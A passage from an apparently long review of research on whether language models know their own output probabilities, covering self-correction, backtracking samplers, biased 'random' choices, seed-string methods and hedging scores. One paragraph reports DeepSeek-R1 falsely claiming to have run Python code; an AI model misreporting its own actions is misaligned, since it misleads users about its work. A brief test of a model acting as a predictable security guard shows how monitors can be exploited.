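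A model can recover from altered reasoning without reporting the alteration. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested seven kinds of disruption and found that reasoning models generally recovered. However, the models tested in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* often followed unhelpful thoughts that an experimenter inserted into their reasoning, even though they were good at identifying most of these thoughts when asked. Larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones after a short irrelevant thought. Recognising a bad passage and recovering from it are therefore separate abilities.

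### The seahorse emoji

There is no seahorse emoji, but many chatbots say there is when someone asks for it. They produce a fish or some other animal, remark that this is wrong, and try again, sometimes many times. In an essay that *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes, Theia Vogel suggests that models may have picked up the belief from people who share it, or inferred it from the many other sea animals that do have emoji.

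*Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes an explanation of how the wrong symbol appears. The network produces a final vector that combines "seahorse" with "emoji", just as it would produce a vector close to "hello" to write "hello". The output layer compares this vector with the vector for each token in the vocabulary. No token matches, so the nearest alternatives get the highest scores, and the sampler draws one of them.

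The wrong emoji may therefore be the most probable token available, and the model can still detect the error by comparing the emoji with the request. Noticing an error is thus different from noticing a low probability. The correction comes late because the mismatch arises in the output layer, so the model can detect it only when the emoji comes back as input. The next attempt can fail the same way, since the network can build the same vector and the vocabulary still has no matching token.

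### Corrections in the text

A model can't delete a mistake it has written, so it has to write a correction. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers pushed models off topic by altering their internal states, and the models sometimes stopped and started again. Certain internal features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic passages as in replies without a correction, and in a representative case they began to change before the correction appeared. But models also restarted when the researchers supplied the off-topic text instead, so a model doesn't have to detect the interference to restart, and the text alone may be enough.

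In reasoning models, corrections often begin with "Wait". In one family of models, *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) found internal features just before this word that predict it and influence the reasoning that follows. Goodfire's *reasoning theater* reports that such turning points seem to occur in replies where the model is genuinely uncertain.

The word "wait" is an unreliable sign that a model has noticed an error. *Oops, Wait* (2026) finds that a model is still reconsidering when "wait" comes before a jump in the probability of the answer, but is usually double-checking or summarising when it comes afterwards. Training can also make the word a habit. In *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), an OLMo model's trace for one problem contained 10 uses of "wait" before reinforcement learning and 36 at the end of it, though the traces were of broadly similar length.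 By then the model sometimes used the word when restating values that were already correct, as in "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

Developers can teach corrections directly. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a method for building training examples in which researchers cut off a wrong solution at its first error, add "However", "but" or "wait", and have a model write the rest. In one example, the solution calculates two and a half dozen pens as 24 + 18 = 42, then continues with a remark that something doesn't feel right and a second look at what "two and one-half dozens" means. Such examples train error detection rather than reports of probability, because they link the correction to an arithmetic mistake and contain no information about how probable the wrong step was under the model.

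Models have more trouble finding an error than fixing it. von Recum and colleagues cite earlier work in which models could fix a mistake when told where it was, but struggled to find the first mistake in a chain of reasoning. Without outside hints, models also often changed correct answers to wrong ones. The paper also describes two training methods, SCoRe and S²R, that use reinforcement learning to improve self-correction. SCoRe trains the model to make better second attempts, and S²R rewards it for both checking and correcting its work.

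### Samplers that go back

A sampler can revise text that the model has already written, so the model doesn't need to write a correction. *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (Gat, Shaul and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called Resample-Previous-Tokens. In its simplest form, the method draws two tokens in the ordinary way. It then redraws the first, using the earlier text and the second token as context, and redraws the second to follow the new first token. It can repeat the redraws several times before moving on.

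Suppose an odd word had a probability of 0.001 and an ordinary word had 0.999, and the sampler drew the odd one. If the next token was a full stop, equally likely after either word, redrawing the word conditional on that token gives the ordinary word 99.9% of the time. But the next token may fit the odd word better. If it has a probability of 0.5 after the odd word and only 0.0001 after the ordinary one, redrawing gives the odd word again 83% of the time.

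An ordinary model can't redraw this way because it has learned to predict tokens only from the text before them. Gat and colleagues therefore moved some tokens a short distance to the right in the training text, so that the model predicted each one after seeing what followed it. They added position information to indicate which token to predict. After they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model this way on 100 billion tokens, its scores on reasoning and programming tests rose by about 5% to 10% in relative terms.

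The method's gain comes from better probability estimates, since predicting a token is easier with the following token in view. It doesn't simply make rare words rarer: if all the model's probabilities were exact, redrawing would leave every pair of tokens as common as before, including the odd ones. Gat and colleagues prove that the method has a smaller error bound than ordinary sampling if the advantage of seeing the following token is large enough to outweigh a factor that depends on the text.

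*REWIND* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes back further and needs no extra training. Its program measures the entropy at every position of a reply and finds the highest peak. It then finds the sharpest rise among the few tokens leading up to that peak, assuming the problem began there. With entropies of 0.1, 0.2, 1.5, 1.6 and 2.0, the peak is at the fifth token but the sharpest rise is at the third. From the sharpest rise, the program moves back to a nearby punctuation mark or other boundary and has the model write a new continuation from there. It keeps or rejects the continuation using a partly random rule that favours text to which the model gives a higher probability.

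Entropy carries some information about errors. Ding and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer 500 mathematics problems 20 times each. Among problems with both right and wrong answers, average entropy was about 112% higher in the wrong answers. Average entropy distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.746, compared with 0.724 for the largest single rise in entropy and 0.677 for peak entropy. Wrong answers had lower entropy on problems the model usually failed, so entropy is the weakest signal of error where the model is consistently wrong.

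REWIND had the highest accuracy in all 15 combinations of model and test, beating the strongest alternative by 0.51 to 10 percentage points. The largest gain was on a 2025 mathematics competition, where a small DeepSeek model went from 16.67% to 26.67%, or three more problems out of 30. The closest comparison is with Power Sampling, which makes ten revisions at random places in each block of text. REWIND makes ten random revisions plus one guided by entropy, so it uses slightly more computation. In separate tests, both the search for the sharpest rise and the adjustment to a boundary helped.

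The two samplers and min-p don't require the model to detect that a token was improbable, because a program outside the network uses the probabilities directly. Written corrections do depend on the network, which has to detect that the text is wrong or out of place. Gemma's stored assessment of its answers might help it do this. A low probability can contribute to that judgement, but the seahorse replies show that it isn't necessary.

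Samplers that backtrack also make it harder for a model to report whether it nearly gave a different answer. When REWIND accepts a new continuation, it discards the old one, and the model continues from text that contains no record of the old answer or of the change.

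## Models asked to behave randomly

Sampling an unlikely token can spoil a reply, but some requests call for a random answer. If a thousand people ask a model to flip a fair coin, about half should get heads.

To act like a fair coin in a one-word reply, a language model has to give "heads" and "tails" equal probability and leave the choice to the sampler. Asking for a coin flip therefore tests whether the model can make its next-token distribution match a description, which is a practical kind of self-knowledge. A model that treats the request as having one best answer will put nearly all the probability on one word. At temperature zero there is no random draw, so everyone who sends the same prompt gets the same result.

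An uneven coin is harder for a model to simulate than a fair one, because the sampling temperature changes the odds. Suppose a model should answer "heads" 70% of the time, and its network gives "heads" a probability of exactly 0.7. The sampler will draw heads 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, but 84% of the time at 0.5 and 60% at 2. To get the right frequency, the network would have to correct for the temperature, which it normally can't read. Temperature doesn't affect a fair coin, because two equal logits give equal probabilities at every temperature above zero.

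### Favourite numbers

Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, asked six models for a random number between 1 and 5, 10 or 100. Each model received each request 100 separate times in each of seven languages and at each of six temperatures from 0.1 to 2, for a total of 75,600 requests. Between 1 and 5, the models mostly chose 3 or 4. Between 1 and 10, they strongly preferred 7, which made up about 80% of the answers from GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0. Between 1 and 100, common choices included 37, 42, 47 and 73.

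Raising the temperature often changed little. Even at a temperature of 2, Gemini 2.0 answered 7 every time in English, though only 34% of the time in Japanese.

People also favour 7 when asked for a random number, and Coronado-Blázquez attributes the models' choices to human habits in the training data. The models seem to have learned which numbers people give when trying to be random. They aren't simply repeating the most common numbers, because 1 is very common in ordinary text and they almost never chose it.

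Post-training appears to make the preferences much stronger. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models for a random digit from 0 to 9 and read the next-token probabilities directly. An OLMo 3 model trained to reason gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%, while its base version gave every digit between 6% and 14%. The Qwen3 model they tested showed a similar contrast. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports that instruction tuning creates and sharpens rules of thumb for choosing numbers. This fits with how post-training generally tends to narrow a model's distributions.

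These probabilities also explain why raising the temperature is a poor way to make the models' choices random. The OLMo model gave the digit 1 a probability of 0.02%, and 3 was about 3,500 times as likely. At a temperature of 2, 3 would still be about 59 times as likely. When Gu, De and colleagues raised the temperature as high as 10, the samples still failed statistical tests, and the models often failed to give a number in the required format.

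Some preferences depend on an option's position in the prompt. When Gu, De and colleagues listed five actions as left, right, up, down and fire, the model favoured "up". When they changed the order to up, down, left, right and fire, it favoured "left" and "right". Gemini models that wrote multiple-choice questions tended to make C the correct answer.

Such habits matter if someone can exploit them. In another test, Gemini models acted as a security guard who picks one of four servers to inspect, and were told to choose each equally often. An attacker facing a truly random guard would succeed 75% of the time. An attacker who targeted the server that the model inspected least would succeed 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

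### What models write about their own randomness

Coronado-Blázquez asked models for a number and nothing else, but some added notes about how it was generated. One note from Phi-4 reads, "As an AI language model, I cannot generate true randomness." Another reads, "The number is randomly generated and will differ each time you ask for one."

The first note is defensible as a description of the network, which computes the same probabilities every time it reads the same text, but it leaves out the sampler, which draws at random. The second note is a prediction about Phi-4's own answers, and it is mostly wrong, because a model that answers 7 in 80% of cases will give the same answer twice in a row at least 64% of the time.

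A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote out its reasoning before choosing a number. In more than 60% of cases it suggested running a Python function, and it often claimed to have run one, although it couldn't execute code. In about 30% of cases it proposed using personal details it doesn't have, such as its birthday or phone number. Its final answer often differed from the number it had reached in its reasoning. Like the Gemini model's claim to have read its poem aloud, these accounts are not reliable descriptions of how the model produced its output.

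DeepSeek-R1 had a better idea in about half of the cases. It noted that a language model can produce random text, and proposed picking a random word and turning its letters into a number. This uses randomness the system really has, and researchers later developed a similar procedure that works well.

### A thousand numbers in one reply

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 probability distributions. These ranged from a coin that lands on one side 70% of the time to bell curves and distributions with many extreme values. For each distribution, each model wrote 1,000 samples in a single reply, then answered 1,000 separate requests for one sample each. A set of samples passed if a statistical test at the 1% level couldn't distinguish it from the target distribution. Genuine random samples from that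 distribution would pass about 99% of the time.

When the models wrote all the samples in one reply, the median model passed one of 15 distributions (7%), and the best passed six. When the samples came from separate requests, 10 of the 11 models passed none, and the other passed only the uneven coin. On that coin, seven models missed the target frequency by around 30 percentage points, the same error a model would make by giving the more likely result every time.

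The two procedures give different results because a model writing a list can see its earlier values. If the list so far has seven heads and one tail, the model can even it up by writing more tails. When each flip is a separate request, the model has no earlier flips to balance against, so the results show its full bias.

Balancing a list doesn't require random choices. A model that always wrote heads, tails, heads, tails would get the frequencies right, and the tests that Zhao and colleagues used don't depend on the order of the samples. Gu, De and colleagues checked the order and found lists in which the values repeated every ten samples. Across many runs, the first value in each list also didn't match the target distribution. That value is the closest equivalent to a separate request, since the model has no earlier samples to balance.

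*D-Models and E-Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same thing in the next-token probabilities. Eight models were asked to write lists of the digits 1 to 9 in which 4 appeared 20% of the time and every other digit 10%. DeepSeek-V3's lists came close to these frequencies, with an average error of about 0.01 per digit. But its next-token probabilities at each step differed from the target by an average of 0.18 per digit, close to the 0.2 that would result from putting all the probability on one digit each time. The model was balancing the list as it went, and almost nothing was left to sampling. Mistral-Small's error at each step was only 0.05, so sampling did determine much of its list. The two methods would be hard to tell apart from the finished lists alone.

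### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told models how often a biased coin lands heads, then compared three ways for the models to express that distribution: the next-token probabilities of H and T, a sequence of 30 flips, and a stated distribution. The next-token probabilities were badly off, while the sequences and stated distributions were much closer to the bias the models had been given.

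They repeated the comparison with surveys, asking models how groups such as Democrats or Republicans would answer a question. They measured the error by *total variation distance*, the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions equal. For GPT-4, the distance from the real survey results was 0.229 when it stated the distribution, 0.278 when it wrote a sequence of 30 answers, and 0.550 when they used its next-token probabilities. The next-token probabilities were less accurate than assuming every answer was equally common, which gave 0.363.

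Meister and colleagues call the difference between stating a distribution and sampling from it the "knowledge-to-simulation gap". Across five models, the error was 9% to 44% larger for sampled sequences than for stated distributions. Part of this gap comes from the small number of samples, because 30 perfect draws would still be an average distance of 0.115 from the target distribution.

The gap is much wider when a model gives one sample per request. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports average distances of 0.43 to 0.52 for single samples, even after the prompt named the bias, gave examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. The distance fell to 0.03 when the model stated the probabilities or wrote a list of samples in one reply. The paper counts the list as a description of the distribution, which makes sense if models balance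 the samples as they write a list.

Next-token probabilities can be wrong even when a model isn't asked to choose randomly. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) tested models on passages that imply exact odds for the next word, such as 98 to 99 between "red" and "blue", and found that the models' probabilities did not match those odds.

A model can also be better at sampling from a distribution than at describing it. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models described the distribution of human behaviour more accurately than they sampled from it, but models trained on behavioural data tended to do the opposite. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second at sampling and last at describing. Models that sampled the distribution well otherwise tended to describe it well too, with those trained on behavioural data as the main exception.

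These stated distributions describe how a coin or a group of voters behaves, not the model's own output probabilities, so they can be accurate even if the model's next-token probabilities are very different. An accurate self-report for the biased coin would be that the model nearly always answers heads.

Training can bring a model's sampling closer to a target distribution. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of replies to each prompt. It scored each reply according to whether the model was producing that outcome too often or too rarely. A single score for the whole group would teach the model nothing, because the method learns only from differences in reward within the group. The training substantially reduced the distance to target distributions that the model hadn't seen in training. It makes the model's sampling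 fit the description by changing the sampling, not the description.

### Random numbers from outside

A program can easily supply the randomness that a model lacks. When Gu, De and colleagues gave models a random number between 0 and 1, the larger ones could convert it into a sample from the requested distribution. For example, Qwen3-32B had to choose one of seven colours using the number 0.639. It multiplied this by 7, rounded down to 4 and chose purple, the colour at position 4 when counting from zero. In the Qwen3 family, models with at least 4 billion parameters did this reliably for digits, and those with at least 8 billion could also sample from a bell curve.

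Models can work through a random-number program in written reasoning, without running it. Given the code and a starting value (a seed), Qwen3-8B produced the program's exact output for a random digit 97.5% of the time. But when models had to choose the seed themselves, they favoured certain seeds and the bias returned.

Letting a model run code doesn't always make its answers random. Gemini models wrote correct code for a random digit but didn't set a seed, and the software environment seems to have used the same seed each time. Separate requests therefore kept returning the same few numbers. Prompting the models to take the seed from the current time improved the results, although Gemini 2.5 didn't always follow this instruction.

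### Computing a choice from an arbitrary string

The sampler already makes a random draw for every token. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) uses this randomness by changing only the prompt. The model first writes an arbitrary string of characters, then calculates its choice from the string.

The models often did this by adding up the characters' numerical codes and taking a remainder. For a string beginning "K7m", the first three codes are 75, 55 and 109, which add up to 239. For a fair coin, the model could divide the total by 2 and call a remainder of 0 heads and a remainder of 1 tails. For a coin that lands heads 30% of the time, it could divide by 10 and call remainders of 0, 1 and 2 heads.

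This works even though the characters themselves are far from random, because combining many biased draws can give a nearly fair one. Take a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, flip it repeatedly, and ask whether the number of heads is even. After one flip, the number is even only if the coin landed tails, which has a probability of 10%. After two flips, it is even if both landed heads or both landed tails, with a probability of 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. Each further flip reduces the distance from 50% by a fifth and switches its direction:

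`P(even number of heads) = ½ + ½ × (1 − 2 × 0.9)^n`

| Flips (n) | Probability of an even number of heads |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 82.0% |
| 3 | 24.4% |
| 10 | 55.4% |
| 20 | 50.6% |

So twenty flips of a heavily biased coin can be combined into one nearly fair flip. In the character example, each flip corresponds to whether a character's code is odd or even. Misaki and Akiba prove a general version of this result for remainders, and show that the error shrinks with every character that isn't too heavily biased.

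They tested the method by asking DeepSeek-R1 for 100 choices at a time in separate requests. The table gives the average total variation distance from the target, with an ordinary random-number program for comparison.

| Task | Direct request | String method | Random-number program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.252 | 0.063 | 0.049 |
| Coin with 30% heads | 0.262 | 0.043 | 0.040 |
| Nine options, one favoured | 0.458 | 0.137 | 0.128 |

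The string method came close to the random-number program on all three tasks. The model could also reason before answering the direct requests, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the improvement.

Longer strings helped up to a point. On the task with nine options, the distance was 0.446 with 8 characters, 0.141 with about 24, and 0.264 with about 140. Misaki and Akiba attribute the later rise to arithmetic mistakes. Weak arithmetic may also explain why the method made Qwen3-1.7B much worse at flipping a fair coin.

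### When the strings repeat

The parity calculation assumes that the flips are independent. If the coin were flipped once and the result copied twenty times, the number of heads would be 20 or 0, which is always even. If ten of the twenty results were the same in every run, only the other ten would make the parity less predictable. The probability of an even number of heads would then be 55.4% if the fixed results contained an even number of heads, or 44.6% if they contained an odd number.

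When QwQ-32B wrote 1,000 random strings to simulate a fair coin, 947 of them began with "7". This repetition didn't bias the results when the model used the whole string, but in 50 replies it based the choice on the first character alone. Of those 50 strings, the 45 that began with "7" gave 43 tails and 2 heads. Without these 50 replies, the results were close to even.

In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5-27B for random 16-character strings, and it repeatedly began them with the same eight characters, "K7mP9xQ2". They also asked six newer models to write random strings using any of 95 characters. All six clearly favoured some characters, and Kimi K2.5 used only 29 of the 95.

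Their solution is to have the model write two strings and compare them position by position. It writes 1 if the first string's character has the higher code, and 0 otherwise. If a model favours "#" in both strings, each string is still equally likely to have the higher code. Ties count as 0, so 0 is slightly more likely than 1. With 29 equally common characters, 3.4% of comparisons would be ties, and the probability of a 1 would be 48.3%. The model then reads the 16 results as a binary number, divides by 2^16 to get a value between 0 and 1, and converts this value into a sample from the target distribution.

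Repeated patterns can make this method fail too. If both strings began with the same eight characters, the first eight results would be 0, and the final value would always be below 1/256. Guo and colleagues therefore have the model shuffle each string before comparing them. The model also writes the second string with the first in its context, so the two aren't independent.

They tested five models on five distributions and measured the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the samples and that of the target. Comparing two strings gave the smallest gap in 24 of 25 cases. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to pick a number uniformly between 0 and 1, the gap was 0.717 for direct requests, 0.241 with one string and 0.141 with two. With 200 samples, a genuine random source would usually stay below 0.096. Qwen3.5-27B stayed below that threshold on all five distributions, and Claude Opus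 4.6 on none.

The comparison may understate how well a single string works. Guo and colleagues limited every string to 16 characters, but Misaki and Akiba got better results with 24 and designed their method for choosing among a few options. In most cases, the remaining error was already present after the model compared the strings, before it did any further arithmetic. Replacing the model's strings with program-written ones reduced the error further, so the model's own strings are still the main weakness.

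### Randomness without self-knowledge

A model that flips a fair coin this way uses the sampler's noise but doesn't need any information about its own probabilities. The number of heads in twenty flips is about equally likely to be odd or even, whether each flip lands heads 80% or 90% of the time. The final choice therefore barely depends on the probabilities that an accurate self-report would have to describe.

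This method doesn't require the model to know its temperature either, though a lower temperature means the string must be longer. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time at a temperature of 1, it will do so 98.8% of the time at 0.5. At the lower temperature, twenty flips give an even number of heads 80.5% of the time, and it takes about 200 flips to get within half a percentage point of 50%. The model can correct for this by writing a longer string, without measuring anything.

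At temperature zero, no string is long enough to make the choice random, because the same prompt produces the same string and so the same choice. Misaki and Akiba got varied strings from a model at temperature zero by putting its earlier strings into each new prompt, but a second run from the same starting point would produce the same series. The model would go through the same steps and could describe its result as random in the same words, even though the sampler added no randomness.

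## Describing the range of answers a model could give

A model describes itself, rather than a coin or a group of voters, only if it reports the distribution of its own answers. Suppose someone asks a model in 100 separate conversations when a minor politician was born, and it answers "1961" in 60 of them and "1963" in 40. The model would describe itself accurately if, in a single reply, it reported that it would probably answer 1961 but might well answer 1963.

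The report only has to match the counts of the model's answers, so it would still be accurate even if the politician was born in 1958. Those counts depend on the wording of the question and the temperature, so an experimenter has to keep both fixed.

### Scoring a summary against repeated answers

The experimenter can compare reported percentages with the counts using total variation distance. If 60 of 100 runs answered 1961 and 40 answered 1963, a report of 60% for 1961 and 40% for 1963 has a distance of zero. "1961 or 1963", read as even odds, has a distance of 0.10, and "1961" alone has a distance of 0.40. Small distances are weak evidence that a report is wrong, because observing 1961 in 60% of 100 runs only places its true probability between about 50% and 70%.

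Most answers are sentences with varying details, which are harder to count. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, introduced a score called SelfReflect for such cases. They define an ideal summary as one that carries as much information about the model's next answer as a set of sampled answers does:

`I(sampled answers; next answer) = I(summary; next answer)`

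I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The definition implies that someone who had read only the summary would make the same predictions about the next answer as someone who had read all the samples. A summary fails this test if it leaves out 1963 or adds a year the model never gives.

To apply the definition, Kirchhof and colleagues sample 50 answers to a question, then another 50 to test on. They hide one word of a test answer and have a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, predict it from the question and the rest of the answer. This judge predicts the word twice, once given the first 50 answers and once given only the summary. If the hidden word is the birth year, the judge should split its probability about 60 to 40 given the samples, but would put nearly all of it on one year given the summary "1961". SelfReflect is the distance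 between the two predictions, averaged over words, answers and questions, so lower scores are better.

The SelfReflect score is sensitive to fairly subtle omissions. Kirchhof and colleagues compared complete summaries with accurate ones that left out some possibilities and details. SelfReflect rated the complete summary better for 94.2% of questions, whereas a language model asked to rate the summaries did so for only 47.9%. SelfReflect's ratings agreed with those of human raters nearly as well as the raters agreed with each other. However, it doesn't penalise length, so a summary that pasted all 50 answers together would probably get an excellent score.

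### Summaries with and without samples

Kirchhof and colleagues tested 16 instruction-tuned models on 1,000 questions from each of three general-knowledge datasets. They compared three ways of producing a summary in one pass: using the model's ordinary answer, asking for a summary of all possible answers, and asking the model to reason about the possibilities first. They also sampled 10 or 20 answers from the model and had the same model summarise them. They ran a similar test on four reasoning models, two of which appear at the bottom of the table. Scores in the table are multiplied by 1,000.

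| Model | Ordinary answer | Asked for all options | Reasoned about options first | Shown 20 of its answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93 | 96 | – | 85 |
| QwQ 32B | 96 | 105 | – | 90 |

Asking a model for a range of answers usually produced a worse description than its ordinary answer, which mentions no alternatives. Reasoning before answering helped only three of the 16 models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and by only 2 points. Summaries of 20 samples beat the ordinary answer for every model except the smallest, which had 0.5 billion parameters.

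The ordinary answer does well partly because models often give the same answer every time. Qwen2.5 72B did so for 54% of questions, and for those its ordinary answer is the ideal summary. When it reasoned about the options first, its summary offered several options for about two thirds of these questions (36% of all questions), even though its samples agreed.

Showing a model its samples seems to help only a little, but there may be little room for improvement. On one subset of the questions, people who summarised Qwen2.5 72B's samples scored 90, and the model scored 88. So the models can describe a distribution of answers when they are shown samples from it, but they lack access to the distribution in a single pass. Describing it from samples isn't self-knowledge, since people can do the same from the same text.

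Models might fail in one pass partly because they misunderstand the request. A model could take a request for all possible answers as a question about the world, and reasonably list years it would never give as its own answer. Kirchhof and colleagues report that they worked hard on the prompts, but no prompt can guarantee that the model describes its own behaviour instead of what seems plausible.

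The network may also hold some of the missing information without using it. Miao and Ungar could use a model's internal state, before it wrote anything, to estimate how often it would solve a problem. But a success rate contains much less information than a distribution over answers. Two models could have the same rate even if one always makes the same mistake when it fails and the other makes twenty different ones.

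### Stated probabilities for several answers

Some methods have a model write several answers with a probability for each, which looks like a direct report of its answer distribution. The best known comes from *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which aimed to get more varied output from post-trained models. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), that paper mainly evaluates diversity, and an appendix compares the stated probabilities with how often each answer, such as the name of a state, appears in a large collection of text. This comparison doesn't test whether the probabilities match how often the model would give each answer if asked for just one.

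*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compares the distribution a model states with the distribution of its own choices, using travel destinations from one airport. Llama 3.3 70B stated a distribution over destinations and, in separate requests, named a single destination. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions was 0.64 at a temperature of 0.2 and 0.61 at a temperature of 1. This measure is zero for identical distributions and has a maximum of 0.69 or 1, depending on the logarithm used, so the two barely resembled each other. The single choices were concentrated on very few destinations, while the stated distribution was spread widely. The stated distribution would therefore be a very poor account of what the model itself would pick, though it may be a sensible view of where people fly.

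### Hedging as a report of consistency

People more often express uncertainty with phrases such as "I think" than with a list of probabilities. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a way to check whether a model's hedges match its consistency. For each claim in a reply, they measure two numbers between 0 and 1:

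- Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give the claim, judging only by how the reply words it.
- Consistency is the share of 20 newly sampled answers that don't contradict the claim.

The faithfulness of a reply is one minus the average gap between them:

`faithfulness = 1 − average |decisiveness − consistency|`

If the model answers without hedging that the politician was born in 1961, the decisiveness is about 1 and the consistency is 0.6, so the faithfulness is 0.6. If it answers "probably 1961, but I'm not sure", and a reader would take that to mean 60% confidence, the faithfulness is 1.

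A model that is consistent on nearly every question would score well without ever hedging. Yona and colleagues therefore sort answers into ten bands by consistency and give each band equal weight. A model that never hedges then scores 0.5, because its faithfulness in each band equals its consistency, which averages 0.5 across the bands.

They treat 0.5 as the score for wording that is unrelated to consistency. A model that never hedges does score 0.5, but other uninformative wording scores higher. A model that gave every answer the same hedge, with a decisiveness of 0.5, would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75. One that chose its decisiveness uniformly at random would score 0.67. A score above 0.5 therefore means that a model hedges, but its hedges may still be unrelated to its consistency.

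Without instructions to express uncertainty, the five Gemini and GPT models in the 2024 tests never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Adding those instructions raised the best score to 0.70, which Gemini Ultra reached on one of two question sets. Even with the instructions, decisiveness and consistency were only weakly correlated.

Scores have changed little since. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) say that state-of-the-art models usually score between 0.5 and 0.7. A model that hedged every answer to the same moderate degree would score above that range.

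They nevertheless argue that faithful hedging is achievable, because it only requires a model to assess how consistent its answers are, which its weights determine. Eliminating false statements would require it to detect where its beliefs depart from the facts. If a model hedged faithfully, "I am confident" would mean that it would probably give the same answer if asked again, whether or not the answer is true.

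The argument shows that the information exists, but not that a model can access it while writing one reply. The obvious way to compute a model's consistency from its weights is to run the model many times, as the experimenters do. SelfReflect's results suggest that a single pass is a poor substitute, at least in the models tested so far.

### Better prompts for hedging

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) measured the same score for 16 models on ten datasets. The models' averages ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without instructions to hedge, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple prompts for each dataset. Liu and colleagues then had other language models write longer system prompts. The most effective kind described the model as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedging phrases.

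To find out which part mattered, the researchers removed the description of self-awareness and kept the examples. The table shows scores on questions about mostly obscure people and things. Where two prompt writers gave different averages, it shows both.

| Model | Simple request to hedge | Examples of hedges only | Examples and self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
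| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

At least half of the improvement came from the examples of hedging phrases, which show a model how to hedge but contain no information about its own consistency. A model that hedged every answer equally would score 0.75, the same as the highest score, so these scores can't show whether the prompts helped the models place their hedges better or just made them hedge more. Human raters preferred the new replies to those produced with the simple request by a wide margin, but a preference for cautious replies could explain that.

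### Whether "perhaps" has a stable meaning

The faithfulness score depends on how a reader interprets a hedge. A model might use "perhaps" for answers it would repeat 90% of the time. Most readers would consider this unfaithful, but it could still be informative to someone who had learned the model's habits. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tests this possibility with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets.

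For each model and dataset, they gave each hedging phrase a value equal to the model's average consistency in the sentences where it used the phrase. If "perhaps" appeared in three sentences with consistencies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its value would be 0.8. (In practice they required at least ten uses.) They then checked how well these values predicted consistency in new sentences.

The average error was between 0.08 and 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset, and between 0.12 and 0.29 when the values came from a different dataset. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so someone who had learned what "perhaps" meant in its answers to one kind of question would often misread it in answers to other kinds. In most models, the same phrase also went with higher consistency on datasets where the model was more accurate, so its meaning depended on how difficult the questions were.

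Even the small errors within a dataset are weaker evidence than they look, because the phrases' values were close together. If a model's consistency is near 0.9 whichever phrase it uses, a reader who always guessed 0.9 would also make small errors.

The ranking of phrases was more stable across datasets, but largely because it counted the absence of any hedge as a phrase. With that included, the correlation between rankings on different datasets averaged 0.88 in Qwen3-32B and 0.86 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without it, the correlations fell to 0.27 and 0.39. Whether these models hedge at all therefore gives some information about their consistency, but their choice between "perhaps" and "I think" gives much less. Qwen3-1.7B was an exception, as its ranking hardly changed.

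### Predicting a coming word or a later decision

Other experiments test whether a model can predict its own behaviour in a specific case. In one test, Naphade and colleagues give a model a creative writing request and ask it to name a particular early word of the reply it would write, without reasoning or drafting the reply. They then have it write the reply at temperature 0 and check the word. Accuracy ranged from 38.2% for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. Because of the temperature setting, the test concerns the model's single most likely reply, not the range of replies it could give.

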